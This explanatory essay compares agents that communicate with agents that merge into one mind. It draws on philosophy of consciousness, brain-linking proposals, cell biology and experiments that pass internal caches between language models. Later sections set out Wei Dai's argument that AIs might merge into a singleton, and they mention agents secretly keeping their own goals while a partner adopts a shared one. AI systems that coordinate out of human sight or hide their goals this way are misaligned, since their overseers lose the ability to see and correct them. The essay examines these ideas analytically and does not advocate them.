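# Communicating or merging: when separate agents would choose to become one conscious mind

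## What is the difference between communicating and becoming one mind?

Two agents that want to cooperate can exchange information and remain two, or they can merge and become one. An agent is anything that acts on beliefs in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an animal, or perhaps a computer program. Decision theorists and writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether agents would eventually prefer to merge. Philosophers of mind and neuroscientists study what makes many experiences belong to one consciousness, and whether two consciousnesses could ever become one. "Merging" can refer to combining agents or combining consciousnesses, so the two are easy to confuse.

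Take two farmers, Ines and Tomas, who depend on the same river. Ines grows rice at the top of the valley and controls the sluice gate. Tomas keeps an orchard lower down.

Suppose Tomas calls Ines to tell her that his trees are dry, and she decides whether to believe him and whether to open the gate. They are communicating, which means that information passes between agents that each keep their own beliefs, goals and experiences. The call may well change what Ines believes, but it does so by giving her information that she can weigh, or refuse to hear by hanging up.

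Suppose instead that they pool what they know about the river, settle on one ranking of harvests for the whole valley, and let a single procedure decide when the gate opens. A neighbour trying to predict when it will open would no longer ask what Ines or Tomas individually wants. The pair now has rational unity, meaning that they share beliefs, goals and decisions and so act as one agent. But Ines is still the only one who feels the cold water on her hands.

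Or suppose that their experiences merge. The cold on Ines's hands and the smell of Tomas's blossom occur in one field of consciousness, as sight and sound normally do in one person. Philosophers call this phenomenal unity, where "phenomenal" refers to what an experience is like for the one who has it. A joint consciousness is a single phenomenally unified consciousness formed from previously separate minds. The subject of an experience is whoever or whatever has it. A further puzzle is whether the valley would then contain one subject or two subjects who somehow share one consciousness.

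### Goals, bargains and a single decision-maker

Decision theory represents what Ines wants with a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes in which the outcome she prefers gets the higher number. When she is unsure what will happen, an ideal goal-maximising agent in her place picks the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the utility *u* of each possible outcome *x* by its probability *p* and adds up the results:

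EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose Ines puts the chance of a dry week at 0.6. A shut gate is worth 10 to her if the week is dry and 2 if it rains and her seedlings flood, while an open gate is worth 5 either way. Shutting the gate has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so she shuts it. Tomas accepts the same forecast but has different preferences. For him, a shut gate is worth 1 in a dry week and 4 in a wet one, which gives an expected utility of 2.2, and an open gate is worth 7, so he prefers it open.

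Comparing his 7 with her 6.8 would be a mistake, because nothing so far puts the two farmers on a common scale. An agent's preferences fix the numbers of a utility function only up to the choice of a zero point and a unit, much as the same temperature has different readings in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Some outcomes can still be called wasteful. Of the available options, a shut gate and an open gate are each Pareto optimal, meaning that neither party can be made better off without making the other worse off. A gate that jams halfway and spills water onto the road, worth 3 to Ines and 2 to Tomas, is not Pareto optimal, since both would do better with the gate fully open or fully shut. But agents who remain separate may have to spend resources to reach a good arrangement and keep it. Ines and Tomas must haggle over hours of water, she will want to check that his trees really are dry, and somebody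 has to make sure that nobody touches the gate at night. The costs of bargaining, checking claims and enforcing agreements are called transaction costs.

If agents pooled their decisions until no rival remained outside the group, the result would be a singleton. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine. One could even form without a central office if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. A singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent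 agents who pursue their own goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do. The people inside it could therefore still communicate with each other in the ordinary way.

### Two axes of unity

John Danaher and Steve Petersen argue in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* that joining a group mind could be desirable. They treat the integration of agents as movement along two axes, rational unity and phenomenological unity. On their account, rational unity depends on unity in the things that make up rationality, such as beliefs, desires, intentions and the process of deliberation. Phenomenological unity is present when the members of a group in some sense see, feel, hear, touch or taste the same thing. A group ranks higher on either axis the longer its members stay unified and the more properties or experiences they share during that time.

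Two people watching the same film in a cinema might have experiences that match in every detail without anyone having both, so matching experiences are not enough for phenomenal unity in the strict sense. In *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, Bayne and Chalmers (2003) count two conscious states as phenomenally unified when a subject experiences them jointly, so that there is something it is like to be in both at once. They suggest that a subject's perceptions, bodily feelings, emotions and thoughts at a given moment may all fall within one total conscious state, or conscious field. That total state would be a conscious state in its own right, not just a list of the experiences in it.

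On the stricter reading, two people do not become jointly conscious just by having matching experiences. Danaher and Petersen are encouraged by the rubber hand illusion, in which a person comes to feel what is happening to a detached rubber hand, and by experiments that give people the sense of occupying a virtual body. They see these illusions as a template for a "cloned" phenomenological unity. But if a device gave Tomas a perfect copy of the cold on Ines's hands, there would be two feelings of cold, each in its own field. The farmers would understand each other better, but they would not be jointly conscious.

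A long-established couple can rank quite high on the rational axis. Danaher and Petersen observe that intimate partners often sustain a shared agency for long periods, and that quarrels alone do not undo it, since a single person also has conflicting wishes. The couple ranks near the bottom of the phenomenal axis because each partner has their own headaches. The members of a company, which some philosophers regard as an agent in its own right, can also coordinate closely on goals and plans without any obvious sharing of experience. States rank lower than both couples and companies on the rational axis because a typical state contains so much discord.

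It is harder to say whether two people with linked brains are communicating or have become one mind, because the answer largely depends on the link. A direct link can be modest. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes BrainNet, a brain-to-brain interface from 2019 that connected three people playing a game like Tetris. Two of them were Senders. Software used recordings of their brains' electrical activity to decode whether each wanted to rotate a block before it dropped. The system sent these decisions over the internet to the third player, the Receiver, who could not see the game, and delivered them by magnetic stimulation of the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain. The Receiver combined the two signals and used another brain interface to turn the block or leave it. In a second round, the Senders could judge that choice and send feedback, so the Receiver could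 correct a mistake.

The channel is unusual, but it carries only a verdict on whether to turn a block, and the Receiver still makes up his or her own mind about it. This is communication, and three people could do the same by telephone. Lyreskog and colleagues allow that present tools may be better described as means of communication than as cases of genuinely collective thought. They call an interface "strong" only if it is so intimate that it gives rise to a new joint entity, and "weak" if its users merely collaborate as individuals.

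Conjoined twins are an edge case that needs no technology. Danaher and Petersen note that some historical pairs seem to have had a high degree of rational unity, and some phenomenal unity through shared limbs and bodily functions. Yet the best-documented pairs, such as the nineteenth-century brothers Chang and Eng Bunker, could have very different personalities. The corner of the chart where both kinds of unity are highest has only fictional examples so far. Danaher and Petersen's example is the Borg of *Star Trek*, a collective that absorbs whole species and suppresses their members' individuality.

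### What counts as a merger, and how much of one

In the ethics literature, minds merge when several separate minds, each tied to its own person and brain, combine into a unified mind. The prospect has seemed near enough for ethicists to debate whether people should merge minds deliberately, as in Danaher and Nyholm's *Should We Use Technology to Merge Minds?* (2021).

However, a mind has many components, and two people could combine some and keep others separate. Ines and Tomas might come to share their memories, so that both remember a flood that only one of them saw. They might share motivation, so that his worry about the trees moves her as directly as it moves him. In either case, each could still decide alone. Or they could hand every decision about the river to one procedure and keep their memories and moods private. These are all partial mergers, but they have little in common, so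 a claim that two minds have merged is incomplete unless it specifies which components they have combined.

Even within one respect, two minds can be more or less merged. The degree depends on how much of the other's thought each person can reach, how fast and in what detail information crosses, and whether the connection lasts for minutes or years. It also depends on whether the two rely on the shared material to function, so that neither could, say, recall a certain event without the other's brain. Voluntary control is an especially useful sign. Ines can hang up on Tomas, but if she could no longer keep his worry out, or tell that it had started as his, the link would no longer work like a telephone. The speed of the merger is a separate consideration, because a sudden merger might disrupt the direct links, such as memories and intentions, that tie a person to his or her earlier self, while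 a slow one might preserve them.

Danaher and Petersen draw a similar scale for whole groups. In their broad sense, a hivemind is a group of individual agents who together form a further agent of some moral significance while remaining individuals. In the narrow sense, the would-be individuals have dissolved into the collective. They can't be recovered as separate entities and have no moral value of their own. Danaher and Petersen doubt that there is a sharp line between the two, and they think many people already belong to minor hiveminds in the broad sense.

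### Choosing to merge, and being one consciousness

Would agents like Ines and Tomas choose to merge, if they could? And if they did, would the result be one consciousness?

Even if separate agents would choose to merge, that does not settle whether they would become one conscious mind. Agents who merge for the sake of their goals do so to make better decisions. We can describe everything they need for this in terms of beliefs, a ranking of outcomes and control over the gate, without mentioning experience.

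The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) describes a driver, Mary, waiting at a red light. She watches protesters cross the road, feels the warm steering wheel and hears a song on the radio, all at once. A zombie duplicate of Mary would function exactly as she does but have no experiences. It could still report on the crowd and the song together and use both in its reasoning. Philosophers call this joint availability access unity, and a zombie could have it. A zombie could not have phenomenal unity, because it has no experiences to unify. Similarly, describing a merged agent that runs the valley on a single plan leaves open whether there is one field of consciousness behind the plan, or two, or, if the planner is a machine, any at all.

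The example shows only that the two kinds of unity have different descriptions, not that real minds ever have one without the other. Bayne and Chalmers consider it arguable that access and experience almost always go together. Agents who integrate their decisions closely enough might therefore end up with one consciousness, but establishing this would require evidence about their minds, beyond their reasons for merging.

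People who try to count artificial minds face the same division. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether seventeen running instances of Claude, Anthropic's language model, are one agent or seventeen. It proposes to count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, which is a test of rational unity. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists coherence in desires or values as one criterion for deciding which processes in a language model belong to the same mind, and being a conscious subject as another. It allows that no single answer may be clearly correct, and that language models might host several kinds of minds.

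Joint consciousness would not guarantee a single agent. The kind of unity that Bayne and Chalmers describe doesn't require the contents of a conscious field to be especially coherent or consistent. Ines and Tomas could feel the cold water and smell the blossom in one consciousness and still be torn about whether to open the gate.

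## How does a message differ from a shared internal state?

When Tomas rings Ines about his dry trees, several things have to happen before the state of his orchard can affect her gate. He selects the part of what he knows about the orchard that he thinks she needs to hear. He puts it into words, the telephone carries the words, and Ines turns them back into a thought about trees. She also knows who is talking, so she can weigh what she hears against what she knows of Tomas, including that he always wants more water, and she may decide that he is exaggerating.

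Knowing the source changes how much she ought to believe. Suppose that before the call she puts the chance that the trees are dry at 0.3. She thinks Tomas would ring with probability 0.9 if they were dry, and with probability 0.5 even if they were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

P(dry | call) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

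If she had walked down to the orchard and seen wilted leaves, she could have been about 0.89 sure that the trees were dry, assuming dry trees wilt with probability 0.9 and healthy ones with probability 0.05.

A link could instead let the brain state behind Tomas's thought act directly in Ines's brain. He doesn't select anything or put it into words, and she has nothing to decode. She finds herself thinking that the trees are dry. If nothing marks the thought as his, she will presumably trust it as much as her own eyes, at 0.89, although a call from Tomas would merit only 0.44. They now share an internal state, meaning that a state of one system acts inside another as if it had arisen there. This is a partial merger, limited to that state.

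### Cells with connected interiors

Living tissue contains both arrangements, which the biologist Michael Levin compares in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022). In ordinary chemical signalling, one cell releases a molecule that binds to a receptor on another cell's surface. The signal arrives from outside, and the second cell can respond to it or ignore it. Gap junctions are channels that directly connect the interiors of neighbouring cells, so a signal can pass between them without a surface receptor.

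Levin's example is an injury that sets off a spike of calcium in one cell. The spike spreads through a gap junction into the next cell, where it has the same effects as a spike that started there. Calcium carries no record of where it came from, so nothing inside the second cell distinguishes its neighbour's injury from its own. Levin calls this a kind of false memory for the second cell but a true memory for the tissue, which was injured. He describes the loss of ownership information as a partial "mind meld".

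He also describes an open gap junction as binding, because the cell is affected by whatever comes through. However, cells can regulate these channels. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, likens them to valves that let a cell share its electrical state selectively. A cell can therefore refuse signals, but mostly by closing the channel. While the junction is open, it can't reject a particular calcium spike as untrustworthy.

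Levin argues that this kind of coupling helps turn many small agents into a larger one. An isolated cell responds to conditions at its own surface, while coupled cells can all respond to the same events across the tissue. If the cells share too little, they fail to form a larger unit, and if they share too much, they become what he calls a "homogenous soup", in which no part specialises. He sees cancer as the reverse of this process, in which cells lose electrical contact with their neighbours and go back to behaving like single-celled organisms, with the rest of the body as their environment.

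Experiments that Levin cites give this some support. Researchers made the pigment cells of genetically normal tadpoles spread like a cancer by changing the voltage of a particular group of cells. Shifting the voltage in the other direction prevented tumours that human cancer genes would normally cause. So electrical state affects whether cells keep working as parts of a body. The results are less direct evidence that the missing mark of origin is what matters, because changing the voltage affects a cell in many ways besides its effect on gap junctions. Levin's 2019 paper is also about function and, apart from some brief remarks, makes no claims about consciousness.

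Coupling changes the cells' incentives too. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* points out that a coupled cell can't profit by harming its neighbour, because the harm comes back through the junction. According to *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, such cells can't hide information from each other either. Levin suggests adding two moves, merging and splitting, to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players can each cooperate or defect. Each player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

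### Joining two brains

Nobody has built the equivalent of a gap junction between two people, but there are fairly detailed proposals for how it might work. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, define a coalesced mind as one formed by connecting separate minds until each can consciously access whatever the others can. Coalescence could range from light, where the minds only occasionally exchange information, to full, where they combine their thought processes as well as their knowledge. One mind might also copy another's memories while keeping its own way of thinking.

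Their main example concerns the first step in sending a message, which is choosing what to send. An economist and a physicist may together know enough to spot a connection between a phenomenon in economics and one in physics that neither could spot alone. They could find it by explaining their fields to each other at length, but they would first have to know that the explanation was worth the trouble. The economist can't ask for the relevant piece of physics because he doesn't know which piece is relevant. If their brains could draw on each other's knowledge as the two halves of one brain do, the connection might simply occur to them.

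The model for merging two minds is the corpus callosum, the bridge of nerve fibres between the brain's two hemispheres. Sotala and Valpola say it has 200 to 250 million fibres, and they guess that coalescing two minds would take a similar order of magnitude, "probably at least millions". They think split-brain patients have two conscious minds after surgeons cut the bridge, and infer that connecting two brains should join two minds into one. Both their reading of these patients and the number are open to dispute, since some patients seem to keep a good deal of unity with only a small part of the bridge intact.

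Sotala and Valpola also use the biased competition model of attention to explain how the fibres might unify two minds. In this model, each area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, receives its own main input and can often interpret it in several ways. These interpretations compete, and signals from other areas support one or another. Because neighbouring areas influence each other in this way, they tend to settle on the same object or event, and attention consists of this agreement.

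Suppose Ines is looking at a grey shape in the mist. In her visual cortex, "post" has a strength of 5 and "heron" a strength of 4, so she sees a post. Tomas, standing nearer, hears wings. If the two are talking, he can shout "heron", and she can look again or decide that he is wrong. But if fibres from his auditory cortex end in her visual cortex and add 2 to "heron", its strength rises to 6 and she sees a heron, without receiving a report that she could doubt.

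Sotala and Valpola expect the link to take at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate the brains, because a cortical area has to learn from experience what the signals from other areas predict. They think two biological brains joined directly would end up with a single focus of attention, because competing patterns of activity in the same tissue interfere with each other. To allow several trains of thought at once, they propose an exocortex, an artificial extension that would grow together with a person's brain and could then connect to other people's. If exocortices had a standard interface, strangers could link up quickly, much as people who share a language can talk when they first meet.

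Sotala and Valpola suspect that Ines wouldn't notice if some of her thinking happened in Tomas's head. People are unaware of where in the brain their thinking takes place, and they don't feel a memory move from the hippocampus, where it first forms, to the cortex. The point is clearer in Sotala and Valpola's third route to coalescence, which begins by running two people, Albert and Bob, as software on one computer. Connecting one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's might then be no different in kind from connecting two of Albert's.

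All of this concerns attention and access to information. Sotala and Valpola explicitly make no claims about why such processes come with experience at all, so a claim of joint consciousness would need a further argument.

### Sharing an experience while staying two

In *Mindmelding*, the philosopher William Hirstein (2008) looks for a way for people to share experiences without being fused. He distinguishes conscious representations of the world, such as the sight of a blue sky, from the executive processes that inspect those representations, plan with them and decide what to do. The representations are mostly in the temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back and sides of the brain, while the executive processes are mostly in the prefrontal lobes, behind the forehead. He argues that the executive processes also produce much of a person's sense of being a self at a given moment.

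Bundles of millions of fibres connect the brain's temporal and parietal lobes to its prefrontal lobes. Hirstein imagines branching these bundles in person A's brain and running the branches to person B's prefrontal lobes, matching each fibre to its nearest counterpart. Surgeons would disconnect B's prefrontal lobes from B's own temporal and parietal lobes, so B could not be experiencing B's own perceptions. They would also have to connect the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, so that the parts could bind into one conscious state. If it worked, B might truthfully say that what A calls "red" is green.

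In mindmelding, as Hirstein describes it, A's and B's executive processes both make contact with a single representation. He insists that B would not get a copy, which would leave two experiences in two separate fields. The two selves stay distinct because their executive processes remain separate. B would be aware that the experience was in some sense not his, and he would feel an odd lack of control over it because A's executive processes would keep altering it. Hirstein suggests blocking one side's influence at first, or letting the two take turns.

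Hirstein knew of no such experiment on humans or animals, and the proposal depends on whether his division of the brain is correct. Neuroscientists who think prefrontal activity is part of what makes a perception conscious would deny that A's representation could be the same experience when paired with different prefrontal activity. Some philosophers also deny that one experience could belong to two subjects.

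Sotala's *Book review* of Hirstein's later book finds the two proposals complementary, since Hirstein is mainly interested in two people who remain distinct and *Coalescing Minds* in two who become one. It also points out that some of a person's preferences are in the executive processes, some in habits, and some in the early processing that makes things and ideas feel pleasant or unpleasant before the person thinks about them. So if Tomas's view of the river reached Ines in Hirstein's way, it would come with his feelings about the river, which he could leave out of a telephone call.

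### How much existing links can carry

Real brain-to-brain links are far from a shared internal state. In BrainNet, a three-person Tetris experiment, each Sender's yes-or-no decision about a block carried at most one bit. With two Senders and two rounds, the Receiver got at most four bits per block, and fewer if there were decoding errors.

Connections between one brain and a machine carry more information. Sotala and Valpola cite an implant with 96 electrodes, the state of the art in 2012, that let a person control devices and a robotic hand by thought. Reaching even a million connections would take about ten thousand times as many. They also cite cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve through only 16 to 22 electrodes and still let many recipients follow everyday speech without lip-reading, because the listener's brain does much of the decoding. Recipients can still disbelieve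 what they hear through the implant, as with any other speech.

### Language models that pass internal states

Engineers can already share internal states between language models, which nobody can do between brains. A language model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. As it processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The model also stores two more lists for each token, a key and a value, in its KV cache. To produce the next token, it compares its current state with the stored keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. The cache is a working memory of everything the model has processed so far. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys ways for models to communicate without text, including through hidden states and KV caches.

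Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system called LatentMAS that passes these caches from one agent to the next. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn, and only the solver writes text. In an ordinary text-based team, each agent would write out its reasoning for the next to read. In LatentMAS, an agent instead feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps, without choosing any words. The system then copies the agent's whole cache, layer by layer, and places it in front of the next agent's own.

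Across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and coding, Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than that of single models and text-based teams, with 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens and answers four times as fast. On one set of easy science questions, a small model scored 98.6%, up from 96.4% with text, and used 581 tokens instead of 2,420. A larger model scored slightly lower than it did with text, at 98.8% compared with 99.1%.

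Zou and colleagues also estimate how much text it would take to express the same reasoning. Let *m* be the number of silent steps, *d* the length of each hidden state and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Under an assumption about how hidden states encode meaning, the number of tokens in a lossless text version grows at least in proportion to

d × m / log |V|

For the smallest of three models, they calculate that silent steps can be about 236 times more efficient than text.

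They also prove that an agent given its predecessor's cache produces the same output as if it had taken in the predecessor's outputs directly. The second agent continues from where the first stopped instead of interpreting a report of its work. *KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) describes the receiver as continuing as if it had generated the state itself. It proposes adding a hidden mark to the cache so that the system's operator can verify where the cache came from, whereas the calcium spike has no such mark.

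Even with a wide channel, the receiver may not use what comes through it. Zhang and Emu (2026) tested this in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* by intercepting the cache before it reached the receiver and replacing it with one the same sender had produced for a different problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the correct cache raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points. The wrong cache still raised it by 8.33 points, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem. On easier arithmetic problems, the correct cache made almost no difference overall because two effects nearly cancelled out. A cache from another problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and the correct content restored 5.17 of them. Each comparison used only 40 to 100 problems, so the exact figures may not hold up, but the results show that a better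 score is poor evidence that two models have shared a thought.

One model can't always use another's internal state, either. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, gave one copy of a model a passage containing the answer to a question, and gave a second copy the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy answered 18% of the questions correctly with only the blanked passage, and 66.5% with the full one. The researchers then tried to supply the missing fact through the second copy's internal state.

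In one test, the experimenters replaced keys in the receiver's cache with the most similar keys that the same model had produced on other texts, and accuracy fell to zero. Attention depends on how keys score relative to one another, so a small change to a key can change which one gets the most attention. When the receiver kept its own cache and could also attend to the other copy's, accuracy rose to several times the 18% floor without any training, and a small trained adapter raised it to the level achieved by reading the full passage. With hidden states, by contrast, overwriting the receiver's own worked better than adding to them, provided the experimenters supplied the right layer and position. When the two models came from different families, every method of sharing failed.

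This fits Sotala and Valpola's expectation that two brains would need time to learn each other's signals. It also suggests that LatentMAS works partly because its agents are built on the same model. How much better LatentMAS is than text remains unsettled. Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which a channel of this kind matched text but never beat it.

### Is bandwidth the boundary?

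Sending more information does not turn a message into a shared state, although Sotala and Valpola's millions of fibres suggest that it would. Tomas could send Ines live video from every tree in the orchard, billions of bits an hour, and she would still be watching his video and could still suspect him of pointing the cameras at the driest trees. A single calcium spike carries very little information, but it acts inside the next cell as that cell's own.

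More capacity doesn't always mean more sharing between language models either. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a 13-megabyte adapter to translate one model's cache for another. In early experiments where both models had the same context, it could be more accurate than an earlier 956-megabyte adapter. For models with different contexts, they designed it to send a summary of what the receiver lacks, and it ran 8.5 times faster than text. This channel uses no words, but it still involves selecting what to send, as Tomas does before a telephone call.

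Bandwidth limits how much two systems can share and how quickly. A link carrying four bits per Tetris block could not change the outcome of the competition in someone's visual cortex before it had settled. A narrow link might merge two minds with respect to one mood or one alarm signal, but it could not give an economist full access to a physicist's knowledge.

Losing track of the source looks like a better candidate for the difference, and it can do harm even when everyone is honest. Suppose Ines sees that the upper spring is low and mentions it to Tomas. She is three times as likely to see this before a dry week as before a wet one, so if she started with a 0.3 probability of a dry week, she should now raise it to about 0.56. If the thought comes back to her from Tomas without its source, she may count it as fresh evidence and move to 0.79, although neither of them has learned anything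 new. Two people on the telephone can avoid this by asking "who told you that?"

But people often forget where they learned something. Ines may remember that frost kills blossom and have no idea that she learned it from Tomas, and this doesn't make her partly Tomas. She could have disbelieved him when he told her. Hirstein's B is the reverse case, because he has an experience that he knows is not his own. Whether a person knows the source of a state therefore doesn't determine whether the state is shared.

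The power to refuse comes closer to the difference, as long as it includes the power to doubt what arrives and not only to shut the channel. The receiver of a message can understand its content without accepting it. Ines can't help hearing a siren, but she can decide that it is a false alarm. She can also think "Tomas believes the trees are dry" without believing it herself. A cell can close its gap junctions, but it can't let a calcium spike in and treat it as an unconfirmed report. Similarly, when Tomas's auditory cortex tips the balance in hers, Ines sees the heron and can doubt it only afterwards.

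On this test, the language models fall somewhere in between. A model that reads another model's cache alongside its own can give it more or less weight. If experimenters overwrite a model's hidden state, the model has no state of its own left at that point to compare with the new one. Even in the first case, the weight depends on how well the keys match the model's queries, not on a judgement of whether the other model is reliable.

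The boundary between a message and a shared state can also move without any change in the hardware. If engineers labelled the contents of a shared cache with their source and added a check that let the receiver discount them, the cache would work more like a message. Ines and Tomas could have a million fibres between them and remain two agents if each could tell whose thought was whose and set the other's aside. Without those safeguards, a much thinner link could be enough for his worry about the trees to become hers.

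## Why might agents with goals prefer merging to trading?

If a link made Tomas's worry act in Ines as her own, she could no longer doubt it, so she would need a good reason to accept the link. Economists have studied a version of her choice for almost a century, in which people can trade as separate parties or join one firm, and both options have costs. An argument that artificial agents would eventually merge rests on the same comparison of costs.

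### Why firms exist, and why they stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Ronald Coase (1937) argued that companies exist, even though prices can coordinate production, because using a market is costly. Somebody who buys every service separately has to find out the going price and negotiate a contract each time. An employer avoids much of this by signing one open-ended contract with each worker and then telling people what to do. But managers with more to oversee make more mistakes about where people and equipment are most useful. Coase concluded that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

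Economists later called one kind of internal cost "agency costs". A manager who runs a business for its owners still has his own aims, such as a bigger office or an easier week. The owners pay to supervise him, and they lose money on whatever the supervision misses. If Ines and Tomas turned the valley into a company and hired a gatekeeper, they would no longer haggle over every hour of water, but they would have to check that the gatekeeper was doing the job.

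### Dai's argument about artificial agents

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, applied this reasoning to AI. He starts with two corporations that want to cooperate, and either trading or merging can be cheaper for them. Trading means paying for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and missing some opportunities because each corporation has information that the other lacks. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, since the people in the merged company keep their own aims.

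Two AIs would face the same choice, but unlike companies, they could merge by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it everything they knew and owned. While building it, they would have to verify that it would pursue the agreed goal. Afterwards they would have nobody to supervise, because the new AI would have no staff with private aims. If they traded instead, they would have to keep bargaining, enforcing their agreements and dealing with hidden information for as long as the trade lasted. Dai infers that merging might be much more attractive to AIs than to companies, and that any society of AIs may therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton.

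Much depends on that one round of checking the new AI, which Dai thinks would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. An existing AI could show its partner one program and run another, but both partners can watch a new AI being written from the first line. Dai's claim is plausible for a program that contains its goal as an explicit formula. If the builders instead trained the new AI on examples, they could watch every step and still be unsure what goal it would pursue.

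The argument also seems to assume that an intelligent agent maximises a utility function, which Dai himself had previously disputed. He replies that an agent may have goals that don't fit this description, such as answering philosophical questions, but that once it has achieved those, it may pursue its remaining goals by maximising a utility function. This reply doesn't cover an agent that never finishes answering its philosophical questions.

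Some minds might be unable to merge in this way but able to edit their own goals. Dai suggests that a group of them could adopt the same combined utility function. They would remain separate bodies or programs but want the same things. He expects this to work as well as merging if someone trustworthy can verify that each member has made the change. He calls the process "voluntary borgification", after the Borg of *Star Trek*.

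Merging may stop when only two groups remain, because no third party is left to check that each has adopted the common goal. Each group might do best by secretly keeping its own goal while the other adopts the common one. This obstacle applies to rewriting existing minds. If the last two groups could build a new agent together, each could inspect the construction itself.

Dai's 2019 post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* describes another route to a similar result, one that needs no explicit utility functions. Companies gain from size, for example by spreading their fixed costs, but the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. A company whose workers were all AIs devoted to the chief executive's aims would avoid almost all the costs of conflicting values, such as auditing and managers' competition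 for position. Dai sees no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't control a whole economy.

Workers with identical aims would still have to communicate, and no head office could explain every detail of a large plan to every branch. But this need not limit the size of the company, because the branches could run themselves much as separate firms do, and head office could step in only where coordinating them was worth the effort.

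### What a merger gains, and what a contract gains

Suppose Ines promises to leave the gate open two nights a week, and in return Tomas promises to dig the silt out of her channel. Each wants the other to keep their promise but would rather not keep their own. The table shows their earnings for the season in thousands of euros, with Ines's first.

| | Tomas keeps his promise | Tomas breaks it |
|---|---|---|
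| Ines keeps her promise | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ines breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover* gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for cheating a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate, P the payoff when both cheat, and S the payoff for cooperating with a cheater. Here T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0.

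If Tomas keeps his promise, Ines earns 5 by breaking hers and 3 by keeping it. If he breaks his, she earns 1 by breaking hers and 0 by keeping it. Either way, she earns more by breaking her promise, and the same is true for him. Two separate agents who care only about their own earnings, and who deal with each other only once, will therefore both break their promises and earn 1 each. This outcome is not Pareto optimal, since both would earn 3 if they kept their promises.

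If one agent makes both decisions and values the two incomes equally, it chooses among totals of 6, 5, 5 and 2, so it opens the gate and clears the channel. If the farmers split the proceeds, each has 3 instead of 1. The agent has no reason to cheat, because one farmer would lose more than the other gained. Sotala and Valpola similarly expect coalesced minds to have less trouble with free-riding and mistrust.

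But the farmers can earn 3 each without merging. Suppose they sign a contract that fines anyone who breaks a promise 3. Cheating a partner who keeps the deal now yields 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from keeping it. Cheating a partner who also cheats yields 1 − 3 = −2, which is less than the 0 from keeping it, so both farmers keep their promises. Any fine above 2 is enough if a court always catches cheats. If the court catches only half of them, the fine has to exceed 4.

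They may not even need a court if they expect to deal with each other again. Let *p* be the chance, after each season, that there will be another, and suppose one betrayal ends all cooperation. Keeping the deal earns an expected 3/(1 − *p*). Cheating earns 5 now and 1 in each later season, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Keeping the deal therefore earns more whenever *p* is above one half. At 0.9, it earns 30 and cheating earns 14.

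So the dilemma gives agents a reason to cooperate, but it favours merging over a contract only if enforcing the contract takes more resources. Suppose that policing the farmers' contract takes 0.5 a season from their combined payoff, while designing and checking a merged agent takes 10 once. The merger breaks even after 20 seasons. If supervising the merged agent also took 0.5 a season, as supervising a human company might, the merger would never break even. In effect, Dai claims that AIs can avoid the recurring loss by merging but not by trading.

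That claim is open to doubt, because technology that makes merging easy could also make contracts easy to enforce. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent may lose good deals if its partners can't trust it. It could solve this by adopting a final goal (something it wants for its own sake) of honouring its past commitments, and by letting others verify that it has done so. Agents that could change their goals flexibly and openly could enforce deals among themselves this way. Tomas could make himself unwilling to break his promise about the silt and still care more about apples than rice. If such openness cut the loss to policing from 0.5 to 0.05, the merger would take 200 seasons to break even.

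Dai may be right that a newly built AI is much easier to verify than an existing one. Even then, Ines and Tomas could jointly build a small AI to watch the gate and collect fines, without changing their own goals. If the two agents were very powerful, the enforcer would have to be strong enough to overrule either one. It might then count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but the agents under it would still have different goals and still trade.

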